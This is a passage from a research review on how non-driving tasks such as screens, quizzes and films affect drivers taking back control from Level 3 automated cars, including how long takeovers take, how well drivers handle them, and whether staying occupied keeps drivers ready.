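Some of these steps can start early. A Level 3 user always knows that the next task will be driving, so they can change goals before they see the traffic. Someone listening to music can also watch the road before a takeover request arrives, while someone watching a film has to start the second step from scratch. Shi and Bengler also cite laboratory findings that people respond more slowly when a signal reaches them through a different sense from the previous one. By extension, a driver should switch more easily from a task that uses the same mental processes as driving.

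Multiple-resource theory and Shi and Bengler's account make conflicting predictions about Tetris. The game is visual and spatial, and the player's hands respond to what the eyes see, so it has a lot in common with driving. Under multiple-resource theory, it should therefore interfere badly with supervising a car. Shi and Bengler's account predicts that a Level 3 user will take over faster from Tetris than from a film.

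Their meta-analysis covered only Level 3 and, like Vasta and Biondi's, reports differences relative to the spread of results. On this scale, doing an active task instead of monitoring the car lengthened takeover time by 0.66. Having to put something away added 0.63, and a visual task added 0.33 compared with a non-visual one. A task being unlike driving added 0.10, which is statistically significant but tiny, so similarity to driving could at most slightly refine advice about hands and eyes.

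Shi and Bengler then tested the prediction in a real vehicle on a closed track in *Non-driving related tasks’ effects on takeover and manual driving behavior* (2022). Thirty-six drivers sat in a van that seemed to drive itself through a traffic jam while a hidden driver steered from the back. After about 15 minutes of each task, the van signaled them to take over. They took an average of 5.7 seconds after playing Tetris, 6.8 seconds after reading a text and typing a summary, and 7.0 seconds after watching a nature documentary. They were significantly faster after Tetris than after the other two tasks, whose times hardly differed.

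The result fits the theory, but the difference in devices could also explain it. Participants played Tetris on a tablet and did the other tasks on a convertible laptop, and they had to stow the device in a box on the passenger seat. The laptop may have taken longer to put away. The experiment also had no condition without a task, so it cannot show how much any of the three tasks delayed the driver.

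### What later analyses add

The later meta-analyses all found that tasks that occupy both the eyes and hands delay takeovers most. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024) pooled 42 papers and classified tasks by whether they were visual, auditory, manual or mental. Tasks with visual and mental demands lengthened takeover time, and those that also used the hands lengthened it further. Most other factors tested did not significantly alter the effect.

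Studies agree less about the effect of mental load. Zhang and colleagues found no significant association between takeover time and tasks that were auditory or mentally demanding. Liang and colleagues, in a review that did not pool results, judge that demanding tasks tend to lengthen takeovers. Both could be right if the effect depends on the driver and the situation. Jarosch and colleagues point out that a hard mental task can slow the driver's understanding of the scene but also keep the driver alert. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* adds that the same task can affect two people differently.

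Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis analyzed 51 studies, concentrating on roads, traffic and alerts. NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, announced the analysis. Some of its results contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. Sekadakis and Yannis associate heavier traffic with shorter takeover times and urgent requests with longer ones. The most likely reason for the conflict is that regressions of this kind compare whole experiments, which differ in many ways at once. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem. In their analysis, takeovers that required complicated decisions appeared faster than simple ones because experimenters had mostly put the complicated decisions in urgent scenarios. I would trust comparisons within an experiment over either result.

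Researchers also differ in when they stop timing a takeover. The examples below come from Shi and Bengler's comparison of their track experiment with other Level 3 studies.

| Setting | What ended the takeover time | Mean times |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and Bengler's test track | Pressing a button on the wheel | 5.17–7.72 s |
| Real traffic, hidden driver | Pulling levers on the wheel | 2.77–5.50 s |
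| Simulator | First steering or braking | 2.30–3.15 s |
| Test track, car driven by a robot | First steering beyond 2 degrees | 1.01–1.29 s |

The end point cannot explain all of the difference. In another study, drivers in real traffic took only 3.58 seconds on average to press a button. Shi and Bengler suspect that their participants took longer because the lead car had pulled away and nothing seemed urgent.

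### Video, messages and city streets

The meta-analyses mostly group visual tasks together, but designers of a lockout have to distinguish between them. Two simulator experiments from 2026 compared video with text. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had drivers either watch entertainment videos and answer questions or read news and send messages. The car travelled at 100 km/h and gave 5 seconds' warning. Drivers' eye movements beforehand differed between the tasks, but they pressed the takeover button about equally fast after both.

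*Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares listening to music, watching video, and reading news and summarising it aloud, each on a motorway and on city streets. It again reports each difference relative to its spread, this time comparing the same people across conditions.

| Comparison | Difference in takeover time | Drivers with valid data |
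|---|---|---|
| City slower than motorway | 0.68 | 12 |
| News slower than music | 0.50 | 12 |
| Video slower than music | 0.33 | 12 |
| News slower than video | 0.09 | 13 |

Including the track experiment, three studies found similar takeover times for video and text. This weakens the case for allowing films but blocking messages at Level 3, if the only reason is takeover speed. The evidence is thin, though. Wan and colleagues could analyse only 27 of their 42 drivers, and a non-significant difference does not show that two tasks are equivalent. In the study by Liu and colleagues, only the difference between city and motorway would be significant in a standard paired test on the published figures, and only barely.

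The effect of city streets is plausible, because drivers there have more to take in before acting. It also limits how far the main estimates apply. Level 3 cars have so far been approved mainly for motorways, and a delay measured on a motorway may underestimate the delay with a system that works in town.

### The slowest drivers

Many drivers take longer than average to regain control, and crashes are more likely among the slowest. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* misreads the 2.72-second average from Zhang and colleagues as roughly the minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely.

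Takeover times have a long tail because nobody can respond in less than a fraction of a second, while a few people take a very long time. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), Eriksson and Stanton recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical takeovers and argued that researchers should therefore publish whole distributions.

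An invented example shows how much the tail matters. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The bell curve then has this variance and centre:

variance = ln(1 + (1.5 ÷ 3)²) = 0.223, so standard deviation = 0.472

centre = ln(3) − 0.223 ÷ 2 = 0.987

The 99th percentile, the time that only one driver in a hundred exceeds, lies 2.326 standard deviations above the centre:

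e^(0.987 + 2.326 × 0.472) ≈ 8 seconds

A 7-second time budget is more than twice the mean, but about one driver in fifty would need longer just to begin responding. We now assume that these drivers had no visual task and that tasks lengthen every takeover by the proportions in the mixed-effects model.

| | Mean | 99th percentile | Slower than 7 s | Slower than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visual task | 3.0 s | 8.1 s | 2.1% | 0.3% |
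| Visual task, fixed screen | 3.3 s | 8.9 s | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Visual task, handheld device | 4.2 s | 11.2 s | 9.1% | 1.8% |

The fixed screen adds only 0.3 seconds to the mean takeover time, but it increases the number of drivers who miss the 7-second limit by more than half. The handheld device more than quadruples that number. These percentages are illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted their model to group means, not to individual drivers. However, they found that takeover times varied more in groups with longer means (a correlation of 0.82), so a reasonable expectation is that very slow takeovers become more common as the mean rises.

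On Shi and Bengler's track, eight of the 94 takeovers lasted more than 10 seconds, the minimum time the ALKS regulation gives a driver to respond. Four of the eight followed the film. The longest, at 14.6 seconds, followed reading and typing. By then, a car built to the regulation would have been allowed to start stopping itself. The form of the takeover request can also make the slowest responses slower. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment with distracted drivers in which the 95th-percentile takeover time was 5.6 seconds with one form of request and 20.1 seconds with a purely visual one, which some drivers were late to notice.

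### What would narrow the estimate

The most useful experiment would have the same people do the same task on a fixed screen and on a handheld device, and would include a condition with no task. It would vary the urgency of the takeover, because the delay seems to depend on it. It would also measure every delay to the same end point and, preferably, record when drivers first look at the road. Few existing experiments do all of this.

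People responded about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and in 92 of the 129 studies each participant went through several conditions. An owner whose car rarely requests a takeover may respond more like a first-time participant each time. Participants also know that a request is coming, and most experiments last minutes, whereas a film lasts two hours.

Finally, researchers would need to publish every takeover time, as Zhang and colleagues ask, including cases in which the driver never responded. Many of the pooled studies had about 20 participants. A sample that size has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of including nobody from the slowest 1% of drivers. A study would need about 300 drivers for a 95% chance of including at least one.

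## Whether a prompt takeover is a safe one

Takeover time ends at the driver's first intervention, even if that intervention is the wrong one. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane within two seconds and causes a crash still has a short takeover time. A longer time budget would make up for screens if they only delayed the driver's response. But if screens also impair what the driver does next, takeover times can be normal even when takeovers are less safe.

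### Why the hands return first

*What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) describes a takeover as a physical and a mental process that run in parallel. The driver looks up and moves hands and feet to the controls, while also taking in the traffic, updating a mental picture of it and selecting an action. A chime can bring the driver's hands back to the wheel almost by reflex, because this doesn't require knowing what the traffic is doing, but the driver needs that knowledge to choose between braking and steering.

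The analysis covered 89 drivers in a moving simulator, who typed text or searched the internet on the built-in central display while the car followed an SUV at 120 km/h. After about 26 minutes and two easy takeovers, the SUV swerved around a broken-down vehicle. A convoy filled the left lane, so only braking could prevent a crash. The car began to brake gently by itself, which left the driver 4.9 to 6.6 seconds to respond.

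Zeeb and colleagues gave all drivers the same tasks and sorted them into three groups by how often they checked the road in the minute before the takeover request. The longest look away averaged 8.6 seconds in the group that checked most often and 44 seconds in the group that checked least. The groups did not differ significantly in how soon they touched the wheel, which took 1.14 seconds on average. But the frequent checkers braked after 1.63 seconds and the rare checkers after 2.31 seconds, and 5 of the 33 frequent checkers crashed, compared with 9 of the 20 rare checkers.

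Only two drivers in the experiment hit the broken-down vehicle. The others who crashed hit cars in the left lane, presumably because they steered towards a gap they wrongly thought was there.

The difference in collisions across all three groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The drivers also chose their own glance habits, so those who rarely looked up may have been less careful in other ways. The two easy takeovers, which each allowed 12 seconds, may have led all the drivers to expect more time than they got.

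### Normal reaction times, poorer steering

Zeeb and colleagues ran a second simulator experiment with 79 participants, reported in *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016). Some participants wrote an e-mail, read a news text or watched a video on a built-in touchscreen, while a control group had no task. The takeovers were not critical. The tasks did not affect how quickly drivers put their hands back on the wheel, and they had little if any effect on when drivers intervened. But drivers who had been reading or watching a video then strayed about 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane than the control group.

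These screens would have seemed almost harmless if the study had measured only takeover time. Two of the three researchers worked for Daimler, which had little to gain from finding a hidden drawback of built-in screens. Still, 9 centimetres is a small deviation on a motorway, where a car normally has well over half a metre to spare on each side. The control group had only 11 people, and a non-critical takeover can't show whether the same impairment would cause a crash in an emergency.

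Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, pooled 51 experiments from 48 articles, covering both the timing and quality of takeovers. They conclude that non-driving tasks make takeovers worse, particularly when the task and driving compete for the same mental resources, as multiple-resource theory predicts. They found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets impair takeovers, and no effect from the information that cars currently give drivers during a takeover. The time budget result is surprising because extra time is the usual remedy for distraction. Drivers given more time also respond later, which may use up part of the benefit. Weaver and DeLucia still recommend giving drivers more time.

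### From touching the wheel to a safe position

*The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* (Yang, Babayi Semiromi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at Cranfield University in which 14 drivers aged 24 to 30 rode in a modified Land Rover on a test track, at up to 30 mph. The drivers watched the road or used a tablet for one of four activities. The car then drifted about 1.5 metres off its path and sounded a takeover request. The researchers separately timed how long each driver took to put a hand on the wheel and how long the driver took to bring the car back within 0.7 metres of its path, the furthest it could stray and stay in its lane.

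| Activity | Average time between road checks | Average time to a safe position |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | – | 4.16 s |
| Watching videos | 37 s | 4.74 s |
| Reading news | 52 s | 4.96 s |
| Playing a game | 79 s | 5.43 s |
| Answering a questionnaire | 123 s | 5.45 s |

Drivers who had been watching the road had a hand on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds, and the others after 1.9 to 2.6 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels 8 to 17 metres in the extra 0.6 to 1.3 seconds. After touching the wheel, all the drivers needed seconds more to make the car safe. The car strayed equally far after every activity, about 2.8 metres at most, but it stayed out of its lane for longer after a tablet task.

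However, drivers doing the tablet tasks were also 0.6 to 1.3 seconds slower to put their hands on the wheel, so for most of these tasks, the late return to safety might reflect only the time it took to put the tablet down. The questionnaire is the exception. Drivers answering it put their hands on the wheel sooner than drivers doing the other tablet tasks but took the longest to reach a safe position. They had also checked the road least often, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they needed more time to rebuild their awareness of it.

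The differences between tablet tasks are small compared with the variation between drivers, and Yang and colleagues report no significance tests for them. The steering wheel also guided the driver back towards the path, so drivers might have taken longer to recover in an ordinary car.

### How long driving takes to settle

A driver may still be catching up even after the car is back in its lane. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath designed a study for German insurers to find out when drivers regain full physical and cognitive control. In related work, Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) found that distracted drivers could switch off the automation within about 3 to 6 seconds on average. Lower-priority checks, such as looking at the mirrors and speedometer, came later. This order is sensible when the danger is straight ahead, but risky if the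 driver has to change lanes to avoid it.

In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) call the period after the first intervention "stabilisation". They combined data from two simulator studies of takeovers on city roads and measured how long drivers' behaviour and bodily signals took to settle. They also review experiments by Kim and colleagues, by Riahi Samani and Mishra, and by Zhang and colleagues (whose experiment on driving after a takeover is separate from the meta-analysis of takeover times).

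| What settled | Time taken | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and weaving | 8–10 s | Gruden and colleagues |
| The driver's own sense of being "stable" | 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 s in three experiments | Kim and colleagues |
| Risk of unsafe driving, clearly reduced | 20 s | Riahi Samani and Mishra |
| Heart rate | almost 60 s | Earlier work by Gruden and colleagues |
| Lane-keeping among the worst quarter of drivers | more than 5 minutes | Zhang and colleagues |

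These times measure different things, some from the request and others from the takeover. A raised heart rate after an alarm is not dangerous in itself. Speed and weaving affect safety more directly, and even they take longer to settle than the 6 or 7 seconds that experimenters often allow before the system limit. A driver may therefore have to deal with the hazard that prompted the request before their driving has returned to normal. The result from Zhang and colleagues is the most worrying, because about a quarter of the drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane.

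Distraction can affect driving after a takeover in more than one way. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which a mentally demanding task lengthened the time from the takeover to the lane change. A visual task made steering more variable after the lane change, when the emergency was already over. If recording had stopped once the car passed the obstacle, the experiment would have missed the effect of the visual task.

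### Where drivers look on a real road

Nearly all of these results come from simulators, but Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, recorded where 30 drivers looked on a ring road in Gothenburg, in traffic at 70 or 80 km/h. The car seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was steering with hidden controls. The researchers told participants that this person was there only for safety. Participants could use a phone or anything else they had brought. Each participant had four automated drives of four to six minutes. At the end of each drive, a sound played and a message appeared behind the steering wheel, and the participant had 6 seconds to press two buttons.

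Participants looked at the road about 75% of the time during manual driving and 41% of the time with the automation on, when one look away lasted about five minutes. At the moment of the takeover request, 37% of the drivers' gaze was on the road, and one second later this had dropped to 8%.

The takeover request drew drivers' eyes away from the traffic, which some had been watching, to a message and a shrinking red bar that showed how much time was left. In three quarters of the takeovers, drivers looked at that display at least twice within the first 6 seconds. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to its usual level for manual driving, and a car at 80 km/h covers 333 metres in that time. Drivers did no better on the fourth request than on the first.

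These results agree reasonably well with simulator work. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers looked at the road 74.5% of the time in manual driving, almost the same as in Gothenburg, and 54% with automation. They also describe an experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014) that compared two ways of handing back control. When the car handed back control every six minutes, drivers were looking at the road about 70% of the time by the moment the automation switched off. When it handed back control because the driver had looked away for at least 10 seconds, the figure was 58%, and it reached 80% only after 15 to 20 seconds. The recovery in Gothenburg was similar, though simulators may understate how much people look away when they are free to do so.

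The 15 seconds don't measure the harm done by screens, because Pipkorn and colleagues did not compare drivers who had been using a phone with drivers who had been watching the road. A different request might also have drawn fewer eyes to the display. All the participants worked for Volvo, and they may have looked away for longer because they believed that the person in the back was there to intervene. No hazard followed the requests, so the study can't show how many of these drivers would have missed one.

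### Awareness and spare capacity

Knowing about the traffic is only part of handling it. A driver may understand perfectly well that the lane is blocked and still find it hard to brake, judge a gap and steer at the same time. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, therefore measured situation awareness separately from spare capacity, which they define as:

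spare capacity = the driver's capability − the demands of the task

Fifty-seven people drove a simulator at three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and with three versions of a visual memory task. The takeover request came 7 seconds before a collision. The researchers measured both qualities from eye movements and from questionnaires after each takeover. They then trained a machine-learning model on 466 takeovers, first using only facts about the drivers, such as age, experience and driving style. The table shows how much the model's prediction error fell when they added either quality.

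| What the model predicted | Adding situation awareness | Adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Time to the first deliberate input | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| How worried the driver was about a crash | 13.0% | 25.9% |

Liang and colleagues found that awareness better predicted drivers' quick, almost automatic responses, while spare capacity better predicted their first deliberate one. Spare capacity also mattered more overall for takeover quality, in both the drivers' ratings and the car's path. These findings fit the distinction Zeeb and colleagues propose between reflex and thought. They also suggest that a driver can look up promptly from a screen and then manage the situation badly.

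The order of the measurements weakens this conclusion. Drivers rated their own capability after the takeover, so someone who had just nearly crashed would probably rate it lower. Low ratings may therefore be partly a result of poor takeovers rather than a cause. The improvements are also modest, since the model that included spare capacity was still typically off by more than a second when predicting the time of the first deliberate input.

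### The hazard matters too

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, July 2026) reported that the type of hazard affected takeovers far more than what the driver had been doing. In a simulator, 38 people took over when a pedestrian had walked into the road or a crashed car blocked a lane. Beforehand they had no task, held a conversation, or did a spoken memory task. With no task, drivers took about 15 seconds from their first input to deal with the pedestrian, and about 6.5 seconds less to pass the crash. They also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian. The conversation shortened the pedestrian manoeuvre by 0.4 seconds and the memory task lengthened it by 0.05 seconds, but neither effect was significant.

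A moving pedestrian is plausibly harder to deal with than a stationary car, because the driver has to keep predicting where the pedestrian will go. But drivers always met the pedestrian before the crashed car, so some of their improvement with the car may have come from practice.

The evidence that tasks hardly matter is weaker still. The 95% confidence interval for the memory task runs from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer, which includes a serious delay. Timing also began at the driver's first input, so any delay before that wasn't measured. The tasks didn't occupy the drivers' eyes, so the experiment provides little evidence about screens. Azimi and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't extend to all forms of distraction.

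The type of hazard changed how people drove but had no clear effect on their sweating or heart rhythm. The tasks hardly affected driving, but some measures of sweating were lower with a task than without one. These differences make it harder to judge takeover readiness from a single bodily signal.

### Eyes on the threat, and still a crash

In *Automation expectation mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), some drivers crashed even though their eyes were on the threat and their hands were on the wheel. Victor and colleagues attribute this to the drivers seeing the obstacle but expecting the car to deal with it. Locking the screen could not have prevented those crashes, and a driver-monitoring camera would have classified the drivers as attentive.

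*Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving* (Gallouin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides figures consistent with this. Forty people drove a simulator at 90 km/h and faced 16 emergencies each, with an average of 4.2 seconds to respond. Each condition had about 160 takeovers.

| What the driver was doing | Takeover request | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | No | 48 |
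| Watching the road | Yes | 24 |
| Playing a word game on a dashboard tablet | Yes | 27 |
| Reclining with eyes closed | Yes | 40 |

The first two rows differ only in the takeover request, which halved the collisions. Among people who received a request, those playing a game had three more collisions than those watching the road. In this experiment, the lack of a warning did much more harm than a game on a fixed screen, which is why people supervising the car without a request crashed more often than people who were absorbed in a game until the request came.

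That result supports the view that Level 3 drivers may use a fixed screen, provided the car issues a request in time. It also supports doubts that people can supervise a Level 2 car reliably. It doesn't support screen use at Level 2, because Gallouin and colleagues never tested the game without a request. Without a warning, a driver absorbed in the game would have had almost no chance of seeing the obstacle, unlike a driver watching the road.

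Automation may delay even drivers who are supposed to be supervising it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compares responses to hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Drivers supervising the simulated car began their first relevant manoeuvre later than when they drove manually, and came closer in time to a collision. When driving manually, most of them acted before the hazard had fully developed. A driver who expects the car to brake has a reason to wait, and waiting reduces the time left to respond, as looking at a screen does.

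A screen can therefore keep the driver from noticing the start of an emergency and leave less time to discover that the car is not going to respond. Removing the screen solves only the first problem if the driver still trusts the car too much.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Collisions are the most direct measure of takeover quality, but an experiment needs a great many takeovers to isolate the effect of a screen. Suppose that 15% of drivers crash after a request when they have been watching the road and 17% when they have been using a fixed screen, roughly the rates in the experiment by Gallouin and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need this many independent takeovers in each condition:

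7.84 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.17 × 0.83) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 5,300

The same calculation for a rise from 15% to 30%, roughly the effect of leaving out the takeover request, gives 118. Experiments of the current size can detect the effect of a missing warning but would usually miss a modest effect of a screen.

Researchers would therefore have to record every stage of the takeover: the first look at the road, the first touch of the wheel, the first deliberate input, any mirror check before a lane change, the minimum time to collision, and the moment the car reached a safe position. They should keep recording for several minutes afterwards, since some drivers take that long to settle.

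They would also need a measure of understanding that does not depend on how the takeover went. For example, the simulator could be frozen a few seconds after some of the requests and drivers asked where the other vehicles are and what those vehicles are about to do. When a hazard appears, the neighbouring lane should be free in some trials and occupied in others, so that drivers have to choose a response and a reflex swerve is sometimes wrong. Drivers should face hazards both with and without a screen task. Some trials should have no takeover request, to represent Level 2. A smaller set of trials on a test track could check the results in a real car.

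Suppose drivers who had been watching a film touched the wheel as early as the others but steered into the occupied lane more often. If a longer time budget removed those errors, there would still be a case for allowing films at Level 3, but the car would have to request takeovers earlier. If the errors persisted however early the request came, taking the wheel quickly would not be enough to justify allowing films.

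## Whether an occupied driver is readier than an idle one

The argument for keeping drivers occupied on long automated drives is that activity keeps them alert and that alert drivers take over better. Experiments support the first claim well, but there is much less evidence for the second. Several experiments in which activity kept drivers alert found no improvement in their takeovers.

### How having too little to do could slow a driver

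People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them as time passes. Supervising a Level 2 car is this kind of task, and the signals become rarer as the car becomes more reliable. At Level 3, a long stretch with nothing to do may also lower the driver's arousal, the general activation of body and mind.

In the aviation safety magazine HindSight, Mark Young, who has studied underload for nearly 30 years, distinguishes it from well-practised skill and from excessive trust. Someone driving a familiar route may give it little thought and still respond quickly because the skill is well practised. Someone who trusts a reliable system too much may stop checking it, even when fully awake. A quiz might help with underload, but it would not help a driver who expects the car to brake.

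Hard work and boredom also tire drivers in different ways. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) describes an experiment by Saxby and colleagues in which some drivers drove through frequent gusts of wind while others sat in a fully automated car. Both groups became less engaged, but only the drivers who had been in the automated car were slower to brake when a van later pulled out in front of them.

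Young and Stanton (2002), in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, proposed that attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low and grows when demand rises. If so, an emergency can require more attention than an idle driver has available, even if the same driver could have coped during a busier drive. If capacity were fixed, an idle driver would have the most attention to spare and should be the readiest to take over.

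The difference is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose an emergency needs 70 units of attention, and a quiz takes up 50.

| Driver when the emergency begins | Available if capacity is fixed at 100 | Available if capacity is malleable |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 100 | 50 |
| Has just dropped the quiz | 100 | 80 |
| Still thinking about the quiz | 50 | 80 − 50 = 30 |

An idle driver copes with a takeover request if attentional capacity is fixed, but fails if capacity has shrunk from lack of demand. On both accounts, a driver who can't stop doing the quiz fails. Malleable capacity therefore supports giving drivers a task only if they drop it promptly when asked to take over, but many drivers in Wandtner's study kept typing after the request.

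Young and Stanton tested the theory in a simulator with four levels of automation. They measured workload with a second task and recorded eye movements to estimate capacity. They reasoned that a driver who looks at the second task for longer without getting more of it right has less capacity. Workload fell at some levels of automation, and estimated capacity fell with it.

But a driver with plenty of time may simply take their time looking at the second task. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts* favours a similar explanation for some effects of fatigue, citing work by Matthews and Desmond (2002) in which tired drivers performed worse only when the driving was easy. They seemed to be saving effort rather than running out of capacity. The distinction matters for takeovers because a driver who is saving effort might respond to an alarm at once, while one with reduced capacity might need time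 to recover. Measurements during steady driving can't show how long that recovery would take.

### Quizzes, films and phone calls

Quizzes are popular in these experiments because they hold people's interest. Schömig and colleagues (2015, summarised in the review by Jarosch and colleagues) compared 15 minutes of automated driving with a quiz, the same drive without a task, and manual driving. *It's Out of Our Hands Now!* (Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, 2017) compared a quiz with a deliberately dull task, both on a tablet fixed in the centre console. In the dull task, a new letter appeared every 10 to 15 seconds, and the driver had to touch the screen whenever it was a "p". The 56 participants, all BMW employees, did each task for 25 minutes before a takeover. In 2019 Jarosch, Bellem and Bengler made the same comparison with 73 people and a 50-minute drive.

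Miller, Sun and colleagues, in *Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving*, used entertainment instead. Forty-eight students each had three 8.5-minute stretches of automated driving, in varying order: one supervising the car, one watching an animated film and one reading a novel on a tablet. The car then gave them five seconds to take control, and soon after, another car cut in or a pedestrian stepped out.

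Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby (2012) had drivers text or talk on the phone while the car drove itself. For the 2023 experiment in *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts*, 180 students answered spoken trivia questions, talked on a hands-free phone or had no extra task.

| Experiment | Occupied drivers compared with | Alertness | Speed of response | Quality of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schömig, 15 minutes | No task | Better | – | No difference |
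| Miller and colleagues, 8.5 minutes | Supervising the car | Better | About 1 s slower to take control | No difference in avoiding the hazard |
| Jarosch and colleagues, 25 minutes | Dull screen task | Better | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Jarosch, 50 minutes | Dull screen task | Mixed | Braked 0.62 s sooner | 2 collisions against 4 |
| Neubauer, 2012 | No task | No gain in engagement | Braked sooner | – |
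| *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts*, 40 minutes | No task | Less tired | No difference in braking | Similar numbers of collisions |

Reading or watching a film can keep a driver much more alert than supervising the car. Miller and colleagues counted a driver as drowsy after two yawns or one eye closure of more than five seconds. In the last stretch, 13 of the 16 people supervising the car were drowsy by this measure, compared with 3 of the 32 who were reading or watching the film. The paper's abstract gives these figures as 27% and 6%, which understates the contrast because both counts are divided by all 48 participants. Schömig's manual drivers also became drowsier, which suggests that a monotonous road is part of the cause.

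Drivers become drowsy on real roads too. In *Effects of non-driving related tasks in prolonged conditional automated driving* (2019), Jarosch, Paradies and colleagues had 42 people ride through traffic in a car that a hidden driver controlled. Those given a monotonous task became sleepier than those who could do what they liked. They became sleepy about as quickly as people do in simulators.

A film may not be stimulating enough to keep a driver alert on a long journey, though. In a simulator experiment, about 30 people were drowsier and slower to take over after an hour of automated driving, even though they watched a film they had chosen throughout.

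### Does the alertness carry over into the takeover?

In the last stretch of the experiment by Miller and colleagues, the people supervising the car were the drowsiest group but took control first. They pressed the button after 3.74 seconds on average, against 4.72 seconds for readers and 4.77 for film-watchers. The supervisors had no tablet to put aside. The car handed over after five seconds even if the driver had not pressed the button, and the researchers recorded a missing response as five seconds, so the true gap may have been wider. Once the hazard appeared, the groups reacted equally fast. Miller and colleagues suspect that five seconds was enough for everyone to recover, which would hide any benefit of being alert and any harm from watching the film.

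The two simulator experiments with a quiz and a dull task suggest that duration matters. After 25 minutes, drivers doing the quiz took 3.14 seconds to respond to a crash in their lane, and those doing the dull task took 2.65. When a sensor failed in a bend, the quiz group was faster, at 2.31 seconds compared with 2.47. Neither difference was statistically significant. After 50 minutes, the quiz group looked at the road after 0.85 seconds and braked after 1.71, while the other group took 1.18 and 2.33 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 22 metres in the additional 0.62 seconds the second group took to brake.

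This is the best evidence that an interesting task can improve a takeover after a long drive. The collision counts are too small to add much. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the quiz had no effect on how sleepy the drivers felt, even though their responses improved.

Other long drives did not show the same pattern. In *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), fatigue appeared mainly after 20 to 40 minutes, but takeovers after an hour were no worse in the fatigue condition than in the alert one. In *From partial and high automation to manual driving* (Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues, 2018), 64 people could use their own phones during a simulated drive of one or two hours, and the length of the drive made no difference to how they took over. The phones may have kept them ready, or a second hour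 may do little harm with or without a phone. The experiment had no phone-free group, so it can't rule out the second explanation.

The disagreement between the phone experiments is harder to explain. In the 2012 experiment, both texting and conversation during the automated stretch kept drivers from braking more slowly afterward, as they usually would. The larger experiment found no such benefit from conversation or trivia. Its drivers had two ten-minute sessions of talk or trivia, the second ending when the automation switched off after 40 minutes. A van pulled out two minutes later. The experiment therefore tested whether the benefit lasts after the activity ends, not how well people switch from a task to driving. The van was also hard to avoid. Of the 180 drivers, 118 hit it and 26 never braked. With an emergency this difficult and only 20 drivers in each combination of automation and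 task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby (2014) had already reported in *Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle* that trivia and phone calls did not speed up later responses. But that conference paper seems to be an early report of the same data, so it shouldn't count as a second failure to find the effect. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (November 2025) covers earlier experiments and adds no new ones. It still finds no consensus on how non-driving tasks affect takeover time, although it notes that moderate activity can relieve fatigue.

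### Attentive drivers, drowsy drivers and drivers who are only listening

An occupied driver is unlikely to be readier than an attentive one. The drowsiness experiments don't overturn the small delay that Zhang and colleagues found for visual tasks with the hands free. Automation doesn't make every driver inattentive. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2012), in *Highly automated driving, secondary task performance and driver state*, found that drivers of a highly automated car responded well to incidents.

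The argument that an occupied driver is readier depends on comparing them with a drowsy one, and the evidence for it is indirect. Both simulator experiments by Jarosch and colleagues compared an interesting screen task with a boring one. The interesting task kept people more alert, and after 50 minutes it may also have made them quicker. But neither experiment included drivers who simply looked out of the windscreen, who might be bored and still notice the traffic slowing ahead. Drivers also tire at different times, so a group with nothing to do will include some people who are still attentive and others who are nearly asleep, and the group's average describes neither well.

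Even if activity helps, it needn't involve a screen. Gershon and colleagues (2009), cited in *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts*, found that a trivia game reduced the decline in driving performance over a monotonous 140-minute simulated drive. In the 2023 experiment, talking made drivers less tired and steadied the steering of those who had to steer. These drivers could keep their eyes on the road throughout.

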